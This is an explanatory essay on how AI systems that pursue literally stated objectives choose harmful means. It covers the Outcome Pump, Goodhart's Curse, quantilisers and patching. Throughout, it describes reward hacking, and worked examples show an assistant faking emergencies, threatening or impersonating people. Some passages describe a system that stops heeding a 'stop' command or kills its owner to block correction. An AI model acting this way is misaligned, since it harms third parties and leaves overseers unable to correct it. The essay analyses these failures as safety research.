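# How an AI that takes a goal literally can propose harmful means, and why this is not malice, anger or revenge

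## Goals, means and what a request leaves unsaid

An artificial intelligence (AI) system that searches for an effective way to reach a stated goal can choose one that harms people, because the goal as stated does not count the harm against the plan. Writers on technology have described this problem since at least 1960, and it is now a standard topic in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from doing damage. The problem arises because the system pursues the goal as somebody wrote it, which differs from what that person wanted. The system does not act out of hatred, though people often confuse this problem with the more familiar fear of a machine that hates its makers and turns on them.

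### An ordinary request

Suppose a woman gives an AI assistant access to her email and her phone and types, "Get my brother to answer my message." A friend would know roughly what she had in mind. The friend might send the brother a warmer note, ring him, or tell her to wait until the weekend, but would not lie to him that his mother is in hospital or threaten to show his wife an old photograph. Either might well get an answer, and the lie would probably get one within minutes. The woman forbade neither because it did not occur to her that she had to.

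She takes for granted that nobody will lie to her brother or threaten him, that nobody will get hurt, that the assistant will not spend her savings on the project, and that it will stop if he asks to be left alone. Presumably she also wants him to be on speaking terms with her next month. If someone asked her to write the whole list down, she would leave things out even if she were careful, because she cannot rule out methods that never occur to her. The philosopher John Danaher, in an essay for IEET (the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies), pointed to the innate and learned filters that keep people from considering certain ways of reaching a goal.

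People have the same problem on a smaller scale. Wolf-Brenner, in *Make Us Smile! AI and the Violation of Human Intentions*, imagines a vegetarian who asks somebody for a sandwich without mentioning their diet and gets ham and cheese. He doesn't blame the sandwich-maker, who knew only part of what the job required.

### The terms

A *plan* is a course of action, such as "find his work number, ring at noon, ask him to write back". An *objective* is the quantity or condition a system uses to rank possible plans or outcomes; for the assistant, it might be the probability that the brother answers before midnight. An *optimiser* is a system that searches the set of available plans, P, and picks a plan p with a high score, U(p), on its objective U. A perfect optimiser would find the plan with the highest score.

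P is usually far too large for anyone to read through beforehand. Wolf-Brenner gives the example of a mouse in a maze with three possible actions, and estimates that there are "well over 500" ways to chain up to ten of them. The exact number of ordered sequences is 88,572. An assistant that can write any sentence to any address has far more options.

A *final goal* is one that a system pursues for its own sake. An *instrumental goal* is a step towards another goal. For example, the assistant looks for the brother's work number only because it helps to get the reply. A system doesn't need wishes to have either kind of goal. *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* (Fourie, 2025) compares an AI system with a bed. A carpenter imposes on wood the purpose of providing a place to sleep, which wood does not have by nature. Designers, trainers and users likewise impose goals on an AI system,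 and certain steps then become necessary for reaching those goals, whether or not the system has anything like human agency.

The *intended goal* is what the person wanted, including the limits she took for granted and did not state. The *specification gap* is the difference between the intended goal and the objective written into an instruction or a training signal. In the example, the gap contains the bans on lying and threats, and everything else on the woman's unwritten list.

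A plan that nobody intended does not always exploit a specification gap. Wolf-Brenner's counterexample is AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in four games out of five. Its 37th move in the second game astonished everyone, including its programmers, and AlphaGo estimated the chance that a human player would choose that move at one in 10,000. The programmers had never thought of the move, so they did not intend it in any ordinary sense, but they were delighted with it. Wolf-Brenner concludes that "intention" is too vague to base the definition on and suggests looking at whether writers have conflated the unintended with the unanticipated. People use optimisers to find plans they had not thought of, so surprise alone cannot be the fault. A workable test is that a plan exploits a specification gap if it scores well on the objective but the person would have rejected it had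 they seen and understood it in advance.

*Instrumental harm* is harm done because it helps to reach a goal, not because it is wanted for its own sake. The lie about the hospital is an example, because it works only if it frightens the brother. *Side-effect harm* is caused by the plan but does not help it succeed. If the assistant rings the brother forty times and the noise wakes his baby, the baby's lost sleep does not help to get a reply. Harm in the woman's case is more likely to be instrumental because her goal is an *interpersonal objective*, one whose success depends on what another person thinks, feels or does.

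### Two places where the gap can lie

The gap can be in the instruction that a user gives to a finished system, as it is in the seven-word request about the brother. Instructions in code can have wider gaps than instructions in English, because code has no shared vocabulary of human concerns. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, considers a programmer who wants a machine to promote happiness. No programming language contains "happiness" as a basic term, and defining it in other abstract words only postpones the difficulty, because the definition must end in mathematical operators and the addresses of memory registers.

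The other place is the reward that developers use to train the system. In *reinforcement learning*, a system tries things out, receives a number (the *reward*) for how well it did, and changes so as to get more reward. Developers have to turn what they want into that number. For an assistant that gets people to answer messages, they must decide whether a thumbs-up or an automatic out-of-office notice counts as an answer, and whether a fast reply is better than a long one. Each decision could end up rewarding something other than what they hoped for.

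Fourie, drawing on work by Pan and colleagues, lists three forms that this kind of mistake can take. They are easiest to see in an example where a developer trains the imaginary assistant to get replies without damaging relationships between the people involved.

- In *misweighting*, the reward contains the right properties in the wrong proportions. It counts both the reply and the brother's goodwill, but a reply earns so much that it outweighs any loss of goodwill.
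- In *ontological misspecification*, the reward uses a different property to stand for the same concept. It takes the number of words in the brother's answer as the measure of his goodwill, and a furious answer can be very long.
- In *scope misspecification*, the reward measures the right property over too narrow a range. It records the brother's goodwill on the day of the message and never again, so a lie that he discovers a week later costs nothing.

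Many current AI systems learn partly from human ratings. People score a model's outputs, and training pushes the model towards outputs that score well. Brookings' *The HAL dilemma* (2025) identifies a gap here too, because a rating measures whether a person approved of an answer, not whether the answer was true or useful. A model can therefore raise its score by getting better at winning approval.

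What anyone can do about the gap depends on where it is. If it is in the request, the woman can add what is missing once she sees it, and a system that has learned a lot about people may supply the missing limits without her help. A gap in the training reward shaped the system before she typed anything. Careful wording may avoid the problem, but she has no way of knowing the gap is there.

A system can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. Fourie separates *outer alignment*, where the developers have specified the objective correctly, from *inner alignment*, where the goal the system has learned matches that objective. Suppose that in training every polite message got a reply and every rude one got none. The system could learn to pursue either politeness or replies, and its behaviour would look the same until it met a brother who answers only when insulted. Researchers call it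 *goal misgeneralisation* when a system stays competent but pursues something other than the reward that trained it. Strictly speaking, this is not a specification gap, because the developers may have written down exactly what they wanted, but the effect on the brother would be much the same.

### From wish stories to "perverse instantiation"

Storytellers described the danger of granting requests literally long before engineers did. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), collected several of their tales in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, a 1960 article in *Science*. In the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy makes a broom carry water and cannot stop it. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes on a talisman for £200. An official from his son's factory then arrives to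 say that the machinery has killed the son and that the company is sending £200 as consolation. The story is an especially clear example of instrumental harm because the son's death is the means of getting the money.

Wiener thought that such tales assume magic is "literal-minded". One of his examples, the genie of the *Arabian Nights*, does not fit, because he has vowed to destroy the fisherman who frees him from a sealed vessel. A better-worded wish would not make that genie less hostile. The other stories need only something that carries out words without the understanding people normally bring to them.

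Wiener's concern was with real machines. Programs that played checkers were already learning from their own games, and after 10 to 20 hours of play they could beat the people who had programmed them. He expected similar machines to help direct a nuclear war, and since nobody could train them on real nuclear wars, they would have to learn from war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country actually wanted, the machine might produce a policy that won on points and sacrificed national survival. His homelier case was a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt under a mountain of bottles that nobody will buy. (The bankruptcy is side-effect harm: it does not help to make bottles.)

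The warning that people now cite from the article is about machines that act too fast and too irrevocably for anyone to step in once they have started. Wiener wrote that whoever uses such a machine had better be sure that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". A badly stated purpose is mostly a nuisance in a slow machine with an off switch, but Wiener feared cases where no one would have time to correct it. He kept the parallel with magic in a later book, *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964). In a passage that Brain Pickings reproduces, he wrote that people must ask the right questions in advance of "an inexorable magic or an inexorable machine".

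The best-known sentence on the subject comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher and writer on the risks of advanced AI. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's collection *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), he wrote that the AI "neither hates you, nor loves you", but can use the atoms in your body for something else. Yudkowsky was imagining an AI with molecular nanotechnology that could rearrange all the matter in the solar system to suit its objective, and he presented the route to that power as speculation. In the preceding sentence, he made the more general point that this rearrangement is fatal unless the AI specifically considers its effect on living things and people, which implies that an objective that leaves people out is enough to kill them.

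In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called this pattern *perverse instantiation*. In the definition Wolf-Brenner quotes from the book, an AI discovers a way to satisfy its final goal "that violates the intentions of the programmers who defined the goal". Bostrom's standard example is a machine that makes people smile by paralysing their faces. He was writing about future machines far more capable than humans. When an existing system scores well on the stated measure without doing what its designers wanted it to measure, researchers more often call this *specification gaming*, or *reward hacking* if the measure is a reward.

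### Obedient and rebellious machines

Popular fiction has mostly portrayed a different kind of machine, one that acts from malice (wanting another's harm for its own sake) or from revenge on the people who made and used it. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", artificial servants rise up in anger and kill most of humanity. The computer in Harlan Ellison's story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967) keeps five people alive in order to torment them.

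Brookings uses two film computers to contrast obedience with rebellion. Its obedient example is HAL 9000 in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which kills the crew because its mission logic leads there, and its rebellious one is Skynet in the *Terminator* films, which fights humanity to preserve itself. Both readings are open to dispute. Some viewers think HAL breaks down under the strain of keeping secrets from the crew. And a machine that fights only to stay switched on is not obviously resentful, because staying switched on is useful for nearly any goal. Disobedience and hatred are separate things, though a film can show both. Brookings's summary of the wish stories, "The genie isn't malicious. It's literal," is easier to defend.

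Yudkowsky, drawing partly on Bostrom, argued that hostile machines dominate stories about AI because a good plot needs an opponent strong enough to frighten the heroes but weak enough to lose in the end. He also warned against concluding that a machine would do something terrible just because it could.

Someone can agree that an AI need not hate anyone without agreeing that it will hurt anyone. For example, the economist Bryan Caplan (2016) published an exchange in which Yudkowsky restated his view that an AI "doesn't need to specifically hate you to hurt you" and asked which steps of the argument Caplan denied. Caplan readily granted that AIs are not "automatically nice", but he found the other claims bundled with that one too full of jargon to judge.

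Developers who assume that harm comes from resentment may check a system only for hostility and miss harm that has another cause. The assistant that lies to the brother about the hospital would pass that check, because it has nothing against him.

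## How a literal objective picks means the requester would have refused

### The Outcome Pump

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky describes an imaginary device called the Outcome Pump, which contains a small time machine that resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs. If its owner sets it to reset whenever a coin lands tails, people only ever see the coin land heads. The owner can also give each outcome its own chance of a reset. With a 99% chance after heads and a 1% chance after tails, a fair coin comes up tails 99 times out of 100.

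In the story, the owner's elderly mother is trapped in a burning building, and he can't go in after her because he uses a wheelchair. The pump does not take instructions in English, but it has scanners and pattern-matching software. He holds up a photograph of her head and shoulders, has the software pick out the rest of her body, and sets the chance of a reset to fall as she gets farther from the centre of the building. When he presses Enter, the gas main explodes, which destroys the building and throws her body high into the air, away from the centre.

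The pump also has an Emergency Regret Button, which is meant to rule out results bad enough to make the owner press it. If he presses it, the pump will almost certainly reset that future. But this also makes futures in which he wants to press the button and can't more likely, so a burning beam falls on him as he reaches for it.

The mother's death is side-effect harm, because the pump would have given the same score if she were alive at the same distance. The owner's death is instrumental harm, because it stops him from pressing the button. The pump is not sentient, so neither death can come from ill will.

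Suppose the owner could start again with an added rule against futures that scatter the building over too large a volume. This time his mother falls out of a second-storey window and breaks her neck. He could add more rules against crumbling walls and against rescue workers who wait until the fire is out and then carry out her body. Yudkowsky argues that the owner would end up writing down his judgement of every possible course of events, one at a time.

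In a note from May 2024, Yudkowsky said that the story is about how complex human values are, whether or not a system understands them. He rejected people's reading of it as a claim that an AI could not understand what humans want.

### Why a rescuer never thinks of the explosion

A neighbour who heard the man shouting might help or might pretend not to hear, but it wouldn't occur to him to blow up the building. Yudkowsky's explanation is that people do not even consider plans they would give an extremely low value, so the neighbour thinks about doors and ladders instead. He has no rule about burning buildings and gas mains, but if somebody suggested the explosion, he would foresee the woman's death and reject the plan because he wants her to live. The pump has none of the mental filters that Danaher described, so "Get my mother out of the building" is much less safe than it sounds.

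Some early biologists made a similar mistake. They argued that if selection favoured groups with small populations, individual animals would hold back from breeding. When experimenters imposed that kind of selection in a laboratory, the animals turned to cannibalism, and the main victims were immature females. The result is obvious in hindsight, since cannibals leave more offspring than animals that hold back from breeding. Yudkowsky thinks the biologists missed it because they saw only the solutions they would have used themselves.

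### Two scores for every plan

To state the mechanism formally, give each plan p two scores. U(p) is its score on the stated objective, as before. V(p) is the score the person would give it if she understood everything it would do, so V also counts what U omits. Out of the available plans P, the system picks

p* = the plan with the highest U(p),

and the person gets V(p*).

LessWrong's *Goodhart's Curse* explains why p* can be a bad plan even when U is a decent guide to V on average. A search for very high values of U tends to find cases where U overstates V. The name combines Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, with the "optimiser's curse", which concerns errors in estimates. Suppose five actions each gain $10, and estimates of their value are typically off by $2. Another five each lose $20, and estimates of their value are typically off by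 $100. Someone who picks the action with the highest estimate will choose a losing one about nine times in ten, because the highest estimate will usually be one of the less accurate ones.

The same thing happens when the objective leaves out a cost. *OptArgus* (2026), a study of errors in optimisation models, gives the example of a staffing plan whose objective omits the cost of firing people. The solver treats layoffs as free and may repeatedly fire and rehire workers to adjust capacity.

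*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* applies the idea to a language model in a fictional story. The model has no wants and makes no long-term plans. When a user asks for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, the model suggests buying them online. When he asks for a better way, it writes a short program that would repeatedly ask the model for ideas and run code to carry out each one. According to the essay, the model needs no hidden motive to write this program, because training has made it good at finding effective answers and the program is one.

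A difference between U and V is dangerous when the available plan that scores best on U is unacceptable on V. But if the woman would rather hear from her brother before lunch and forgot to mention it, the gap does her little harm. *Goodhart's Curse* gives a statistical case in which the gap is harmless. If a visible quantity and a hidden one follow a joint bell curve and tend to rise together, picking the highest visible value is still the best way to get a high hidden one. According to the page, nobody has yet convincingly stated the exact conditions for the curse.

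### Four ways to get a reply

In this invented example, a woman wants a reply from her brother within a week. The assistant ranks plans by U, the chance of getting that reply. She scores them by V = 10 × U − harm, so one unit of harm cancels ten percentage points of chance. Doing nothing scores 0.

| Plan | Chance of reply (U) | Harm | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apology | 0.35 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Mediation by a relative | 0.50 | 1 | 4.0 |
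| Faked emergency | 0.90 | 12 | −3.0 |
| Threat | 0.95 | 40 | −30.5 |

The assistant chooses the threat, although the woman would choose mediation. The threat is five percentage points better than the faked emergency on U but 27.5 points worse on V.

Of the two honest plans, mediation is better than an apology under both U and V. Someone who tested the assistant only on honest plans would conclude that the chance of a reply was a good objective.

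Suppose weaker versions of the assistant had the same objective. One that can think only of an apology gets the woman a V of 3.5. One that also thinks of mediation picks it and gets her 4.0, so some extra ability is good for her. But a version that also thinks of the faked emergency picks that, and V drops to −3. Once the assistant can think of the threat too, V drops to −30.5. A wider search can never lower the best available U, but it can raise or lower the V of the winning plan by any amount. In this example, it eventually makes a safe request harmful, even though the wording is the same.

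### More capability, then harm

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a much more general version. In their model, a designer has a true reward for every outcome, and the agent maximises a proxy that carries limited information about that reward. They call an objective *consequentialist* if it depends only on outcomes. The woman's objective is consequentialist because it depends on the reply and not on how the assistant got it.

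They define catastrophe using two baselines. One is the best expected result of a policy chosen with no information about the world or the designer's wishes. For example, a robot controlled by an untrained neural network will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but does little damage. The other is the result of skilfully maximising a goal unrelated to the designer's wishes. A superintelligent robot with such a goal might rearrange the world into something nobody would recognise. They set a threshold between the two baselines and call any result below it catastrophic.

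Under the theorem's conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with virtually any fixed consequentialist objective ends up below the threshold. The designer would have to supply an impractically large amount of information to prevent this through the objective alone. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount makes the results both safe and valuable, as with the assistant that can think of only two plans. However, the theorem depends on its assumptions, and it does not show how close a particular real system is to the threshold.

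*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) reaches a related result for limited resources. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, but the proxy includes only some of them. In one example, the designer of a recommendation system cares equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100, so the best split is 5 of each, for a total of 20. Maximizing a proxy that counts only revenue and engagement raises those two to about 7.1 each and lowers the other two as far as possible. If the other two cannot fall below zero, the total is about 14.1.

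They prove that this kind of optimisation can make the person worse off by any amount if the neglected attributes can fall far enough and gains elsewhere cannot keep making up for the loss. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* cites a related proof by Skalse and colleagues (2022) that, under certain conditions, leaving any term out of a reward function makes it possible to raise the expected proxy reward while the true reward falls.

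In the recommendation example, true utility rises at first and then falls as the system keeps optimising. A small calculation in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) can show the same pattern in a language model trained on a reward. Before training, the model gives three outputs 49%, 49% and 2% of the time. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 respectively, so the average is 0.743. The rare, worst output has a slightly higher reward than the best one, 0.64 against 0.62. If training pushes moderately towards reward (a setting of 0.1 in the paper's formula), average acceptability rises to about 0.82, because the model mostly moves from the second-best output to the best one. If training pushes hard enough, the model gives the worst output almost every time and the average falls towards 0.4.

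Developers who check the results after moderate optimisation will see an improvement and may reasonably decide to optimise harder. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, so general-purpose AI needs a limit on optimisation as a matter of principle.

### Why banning the threat is not enough

If the woman forbids threats, the assistant picks the next-best plan by U, the faked emergency, which has a V of −3. That is far better than −30.5, but she would still have been better off doing nothing. If she also forbids lies, the assistant chooses mediation and she gets what she wanted. Two bans are enough here because the example has only four plans.

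Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes what happens as an AI finds more and more possible plans. Programmers give it the goal of making people happy, and at first it tells jokes and helps landladies take out the rubbish. As it becomes more capable, it discovers that it could give people heroin. The programmers penalise that, so it turns to cocaine. They penalise the known drugs, so it plans to invent a new one. After further penalties, it considers paying humans to give people heroin, and then an advertising campaign to persuade people to take it. After each patch, the system settles on a similar plan that narrowly avoids the penalty. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* points out that the replacement may be just as dangerous as the banned plan.

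Patching can work when there are few options. If a program for playing noughts and crosses must avoid the centre square, its designer can check that none of the other eight squares is equivalent to it. Nobody can check all the messages an assistant might send in this way. As a human parallel, Arbital notes that when a legislature outlaws a profitable practice, businesses often switch to a very similar one that barely complies with the law.

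A commenter on the Arbital page agreed with the reasoning but doubted that it would matter much in practice. He argued that reasonable engineers will not build a system that maximises an explicit goal minus a list of forbidden methods, because that design looks doomed from the start. That is a good objection to treating the heroin story as a forecast. But a user who types "get him to answer, but don't threaten him" has written a goal with one forbidden method, and whether that is dangerous depends on how literally the system searches for a way to achieve it.

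Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer a more hopeful version of patching, in which the person revises the whole proxy at regular intervals as conditions change. In their model this produces value even under adversarial assumptions, because the system changes the world gradually and the person can correct it before much has gone wrong. But a threat takes only one message, and the woman cannot undo it by revising the proxy after her brother has read it.

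### Optimising less hard

If the trouble comes from picking the best plan on U, perhaps a system should settle for a fairly good one. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formalised this idea as the *quantiliser*, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. A quantiliser starts from a base distribution, such as how often people ordinarily take each action. It ranks the actions by U, keeps the best fraction q, and draws one at random from that fraction in proportion to its ordinary frequency. With q = 100%, it copies people. As q shrinks towards zero, it approaches a maximiser limited to things people sometimes do.

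Suppose, again with invented figures, that people in the woman's position apologise 60% of the time, ask a relative to mediate 38% of the time, fake an emergency 1.5% of the time and make a threat 0.5% of the time. The 10% of these actions that score highest on U include all the threats and all the faked emergencies, and the remaining eight percentage points are requests for mediation.

| Plan | Ordinary frequency | Chosen when q = 10% | Chosen when q = 2% |
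|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0.5% | 5% | 25% |
| Faked emergency | 1.5% | 15% | 75% |
| Mediation | 38% | 80% | 0% |
| Apology | 60% | 0% | 0% |

At q = 10%, four times out of five the assistant does what the woman would have chosen. At q = 2%, it always does something harmful, even though it optimises less hard than a maximiser.

Taylor proved that a quantiliser's expected harm is at most 1/q times the expected harm of following the base distribution. In the example, ordinary people cause an average harm of 0.76, so the limit for the 10% quantiliser is 7.6, and it causes 4.6. The bound is not very reassuring when one person in fifty would lie or make threats to begin with.

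The proposal does even worse on average V. Copying people gives 3.4, while the 10% quantiliser gives 1.2 and the 2% quantiliser gives −9.9. No value of q beats copying in this example, because choosing mediation more often never makes up for the extra lies and threats. If lies and threats were ten times rarer, and people chose mediation instead, the 10% quantiliser would do slightly better than copying, at 3.72 against 3.67. So q has to be large compared with how often people do terrible things, and the designer has to know roughly how often that is.

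Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested quantilisation on three simulated tasks in which the stated reward differed from the true score. In one task, the designer wanted a hopping robot to travel, but the stated reward was for leaning forward. The maximiser leaned forward and fell over. In all three tasks, the maximiser earned a high stated reward but a poor true score, and the quantilisers did better. One quantiliser, with q = 1%, also did much better than plain imitation at hopping, but quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks.

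Carey also showed that the theoretical guarantee is strongest when the unstated part of the person's goal can lower a plan's score without limit but can raise it only so far, as with the harm in the example. If the unstated part has no limit in either direction, only imitation has a guarantee.

Quantilising also needs a trustworthy base distribution. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilising with drawing an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple, which is very likely to be safe, but then raises the question of where to get a heap one can trust. One practical suggestion, in a comment on *Explained simply quantilizers*, is to sample several answers from a language model trained only to predict text and choose from the best of them. Such a model may well reproduce ordinary human behaviour, but that behaviour includes faking emergencies.

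The risk grows with repeated requests. If the woman makes ten separate requests like this one, the 10% quantiliser has an 89% chance of lying or making a threat at least once, compared with 18% for someone who behaves ordinarily. MIRI notes that quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games and in settings where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

Developers may not want to accept weaker planning in exchange for added safety. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that optimising less strongly would restrict all of an agent's planning, and does not expect the added safety to justify this. It describes training that avoids optimising over long periods as more promising, because such training discourages elaborate schemes. But this would not prevent the threat in the example, which is a very short plan.

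### Would the pump really blow up the building?

Critics of Yudkowsky's story have used the same reasoning to argue that the pump would probably save the mother. The pump resets some futures more often than others instead of searching for the best one, so the chance of seeing an outcome is proportional to its original chance multiplied by its chance of escaping a reset. Firefighters rescue people from burning buildings far more often than gas explosions throw them clear, so a rescue has a much higher original chance.

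Suppose the woman has a one-in-ten chance of an ordinary rescue and the explosion has a one-in-a-million chance. The settings would have to favour the explosion by more than 100,000 to 1 to make it the more likely result. Yudkowsky's own example of a sliding scale uses a much weaker preference. He imagines a machine that pays out money, where $100 is ten times as likely to escape a reset as $10. If distance worked the same way, a body 200 metres away would have ten times the weight of a woman standing safely at 20 metres, and the rescue would still be 10,000 times more likely than the explosion.

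The settings matter, however. If the owner demands that his mother be 100 metres away within five seconds, no firefighter can get her there in time, and most of the futures that meet the demand will be strange. The critics accept this. They think wishes are dangerous when they ask for something that was very unlikely to happen by itself, and that Yudkowsky was wrong to suggest that no wish made to the pump is safe.

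Defenders of the story reply that the pump relies on physical randomness, so the rescue it produces need not be one that people would expect. If the fire engine is too far away when the owner presses Enter, an ordinary rescue happens in hardly any possible future, and a slight disturbance near a gas pipe might be more likely than a fire engine arriving earlier. The critics answer that a slight disturbance in a firefighter's brain, or in the pump's own sensors, might be more likely still. Nobody can settle this part of the argument, because it depends on the physics of an imaginary machine.

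The critics are right about a pump with gentle settings, but Yudkowsky's conclusion holds for one that picks the highest-scoring future or one that scores nearly as high. Similarly, if the brother usually replies within a few days, a light push towards replies will mostly select friendly messages. But if he has firmly decided never to write back, friendly messages will nearly always fail, and a system that must get a reply will need a method people rarely use.

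### Penalties for side effects and doubt about the goal

Some researchers would change the objective rather than the strength of the search. One proposal is to penalize side effects. The designer cannot list everything that people value, but might be able to lower the system's score when it disturbs the world. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell cite a version by Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), who would measure that disturbance as the difference between how the world is likely to turn out with the AI and how it would have turned out if the AI had never existed.

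In the example, a penalty would work well if it measured harm. If the designer replaced V with 10 × chance − w × harm, where w is the weight of the penalty, any w above about 0.37 would make the assistant reject both the lie and the threat, so the penalty would work even at less than half its proper size. But Armstrong and Levinstein's penalty measures change, and the threat may not change much, because it takes only one message to one man. Mediation involves a relative, several phone calls and perhaps a family lunch, so it could easily get the larger penalty. The reply is also a change, and the woman wants it. If the designer exempts whatever changes are needed to get the reply, the exemption covers the brother's fear, because the fear makes him answer. If the designer exempts nothing and makes the penalty large, the assistant does nothing.

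Another proposal is to keep the system uncertain about its goal, so that it treats U as evidence of what the person wants and is cautious where U might be wrong. Suppose the assistant assigns probability c to the woman counting harm as V does, and the remaining probability to her caring only about the reply. It then ranks plans by 10 × chance − c × harm. If c is above about 37%, it picks mediation. Between about 2% and 36%, it fakes an emergency, and below about 2% it makes the threat. So the assistant can pick mediation without being sure that the woman objects to harm, but a token amount of doubt is not enough. Uncertainty also gives it a reason to ask her.

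This protection can disappear as the system learns. *Goodhart's Curse* describes a hypothetical AI whose designers define human values by some property of human brains. While the AI knows little about brains, it treats what people say as evidence and listens when they object. Later it scans a brain, concludes that people most want heroin by that definition, and no longer learns anything from someone shouting "stop!" In the woman's case, a designer might define her real goal as whatever she will thank the assistant for. At first the assistant would check with her before doing anything unusual. After a hundred successful requests, it might have learned that she thanks it for every reply and never asks how it got one. It would then be sure of her thanks and send the threat without checking.

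If no evidence can reduce the assistant's doubt, the assistant cannot learn from the woman's objections. And if it is so cautious that it avoids every message she might conceivably regret, it may never write to her brother.

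## Harmful plans for goals that concern other people

The woman's assistant scores a plan by whether her brother replies. She cares whether he still wants her in his life, which neither she nor the assistant can observe. Most goals about other people have the same difficulty. A man courting someone wants her affection but can see only whether she agrees to dinner. A manager wants two colleagues to stop resenting each other but can see only whether they sign a settlement. Whoever writes the objective has to substitute a visible sign for a state of mind, and a system can often produce the sign without producing the state of mind.

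### When a reply stops meaning anything

A reply is good evidence of goodwill only because people who feel goodwill are normally more likely to write one. Suppose, with invented figures, that 40 out of 100 estranged brothers still feel warmly towards their sisters. If each sister sends a friendly message, 90% of the warm brothers answer, as do 10% of the others. That makes 36 replies from warm brothers and 6 from the others, so a sister who gets a reply can be about 86% sure that her brother still feels warmly towards her.

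Now suppose that every message contains a threat, and 95% of the brothers answer whatever they feel. The sisters get 95 replies instead of 42, but only 38 of them, or 40%, come from brothers who felt warmly when the message arrived. That is the same share as in the whole group, so a reply no longer tells a sister anything. (The true figure is probably worse, because the threat will have cooled some of the 38.)

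Other kinds of goal rely on imperfect measures too. For example, a warehouse robot might get credit for moving boxes that it has crushed. But when a goal concerns another person, that person may also oppose it. If the brother has decided not to write, the plan has to overcome that decision. Anything that weakens his resolve helps the plan, so the harm is likely to be a means to the goal.

Harmful means are also easy to carry out when the goal concerns other people. An assistant that can only send messages cannot do much to a gas main, but it can frighten or mislead somebody with one message. The harm can also go unnoticed when the plan works. The warehouse owner can see the crushed boxes, but a brother who believes the lie about the hospital writes back at once, sounding worried and affectionate, so the woman has no reason to complain.

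### Five things a plan can change

Harmful ways to get a response from someone differ in what they change. Each plan in these invented examples would score well on an objective that counts only the visible sign.

| What changes | Goal and visible sign | Harmful plan | Why it scores well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Sale of a flat: the buyer signs | Invent a rival buyer | The buyer signs before checking |
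| Incentives | Workplace dispute: a colleague withdraws her complaint | Hint that the complaint will cost her a promotion | Withdrawing now costs her less than going on |
| Alternatives | Courtship: a woman agrees to a date | Turn her friends and another admirer against her | With nobody else to see, she is more likely to accept |
| Capacity to refuse | Reconciliation: a father agrees to see his son | Ask him when he is very drunk | He agrees to things he would turn down when sober |
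| The sign itself | Reconciliation: a brother replies | Write the reply from the brother's own account | He plays no part, so he cannot refuse |

Changing someone's beliefs, incentives or alternatives is normal. An honest apology changes what the brother believes, and a discount changes a buyer's incentives. People object to the lie about the rival buyer but not to the discount. An objective that counts signatures scores the lie and the discount the same if they work equally well, and the discount costs the seller money.

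One plan can also make another easier. If a man drives away a woman's friends, nobody is left to contradict what he tells her. And a ban on lying does nothing about the threatened promotion or the drunken father. (Threats are also the means in the blackmail experiments and in AI agents' pressure on software maintainers.)

Deception is a difficult case because it can produce a real state of mind as well as the outward signs of one. A woman who believes a man's lies about his past may come to feel real affection for him. Even if an objective could measure her affection perfectly, it would still give his lies a full score, although most people who want to be loved would not want to be loved because of a lie.

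### Smiles and approve buttons

A programmer who gives a machine the goal "Make us smile" probably expects it to tell jokes. In Bostrom's example, the machine instead paralyses people's faces into smiles, which produces the outward sign of happiness without making anyone happier.

In Danaher's essay for IEET, the programmers try again. They forbid the machine from directly interfering with facial muscles, so it stimulates the part of the brain that controls those muscles. They then ask it to make people happy instead of making them smile, so it implants electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres and keeps people in a permanent "bliss loop". Bostrom regarded these as a tiny sample of what could go wrong, and thought some other possibilities might be beyond what people can now imagine.

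*Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, points out that the machine works on faces or brain chemistry and bypasses the things that usually make people happy. Normally a joke or a friend's visit makes someone happy, and the happiness makes them smile. Each correction moves the machine one step back along that chain, from the face to the brain and then to the feeling, but never as far as the joke or the visit. At the last step the pleasure is real, but people would still reject it because they want to have something to be happy about.

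In 2026, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes gave the example of a system that receives a reward whenever a supervisor presses an "approve" button. Byrnes observes that people tend to think of friendly ways to earn approval, such as being helpful. He recommends adding the words "ruthlessly maximize" to the goal, which makes it easier to see how many other strategies are available. One is to kidnap the supervisor's children and force the supervisor to press the button nonstop. The system gets the same reward for each press whether the supervisor is grateful or terrified, and a terrified supervisor would press the button a lot more.

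Byrnes doubts that a system that starts out behaving kindly would become kinder by earning approval for it. If the reward comes when the supervisor smiles, he expects the system to learn the goal "I want the supervisor to smile" rather than "I want to be nice". The smile is an easier concept to learn, comes closer in time to the reward, and matches the reward more exactly, because a kind act doesn't always get a smile and a trick sometimes does.

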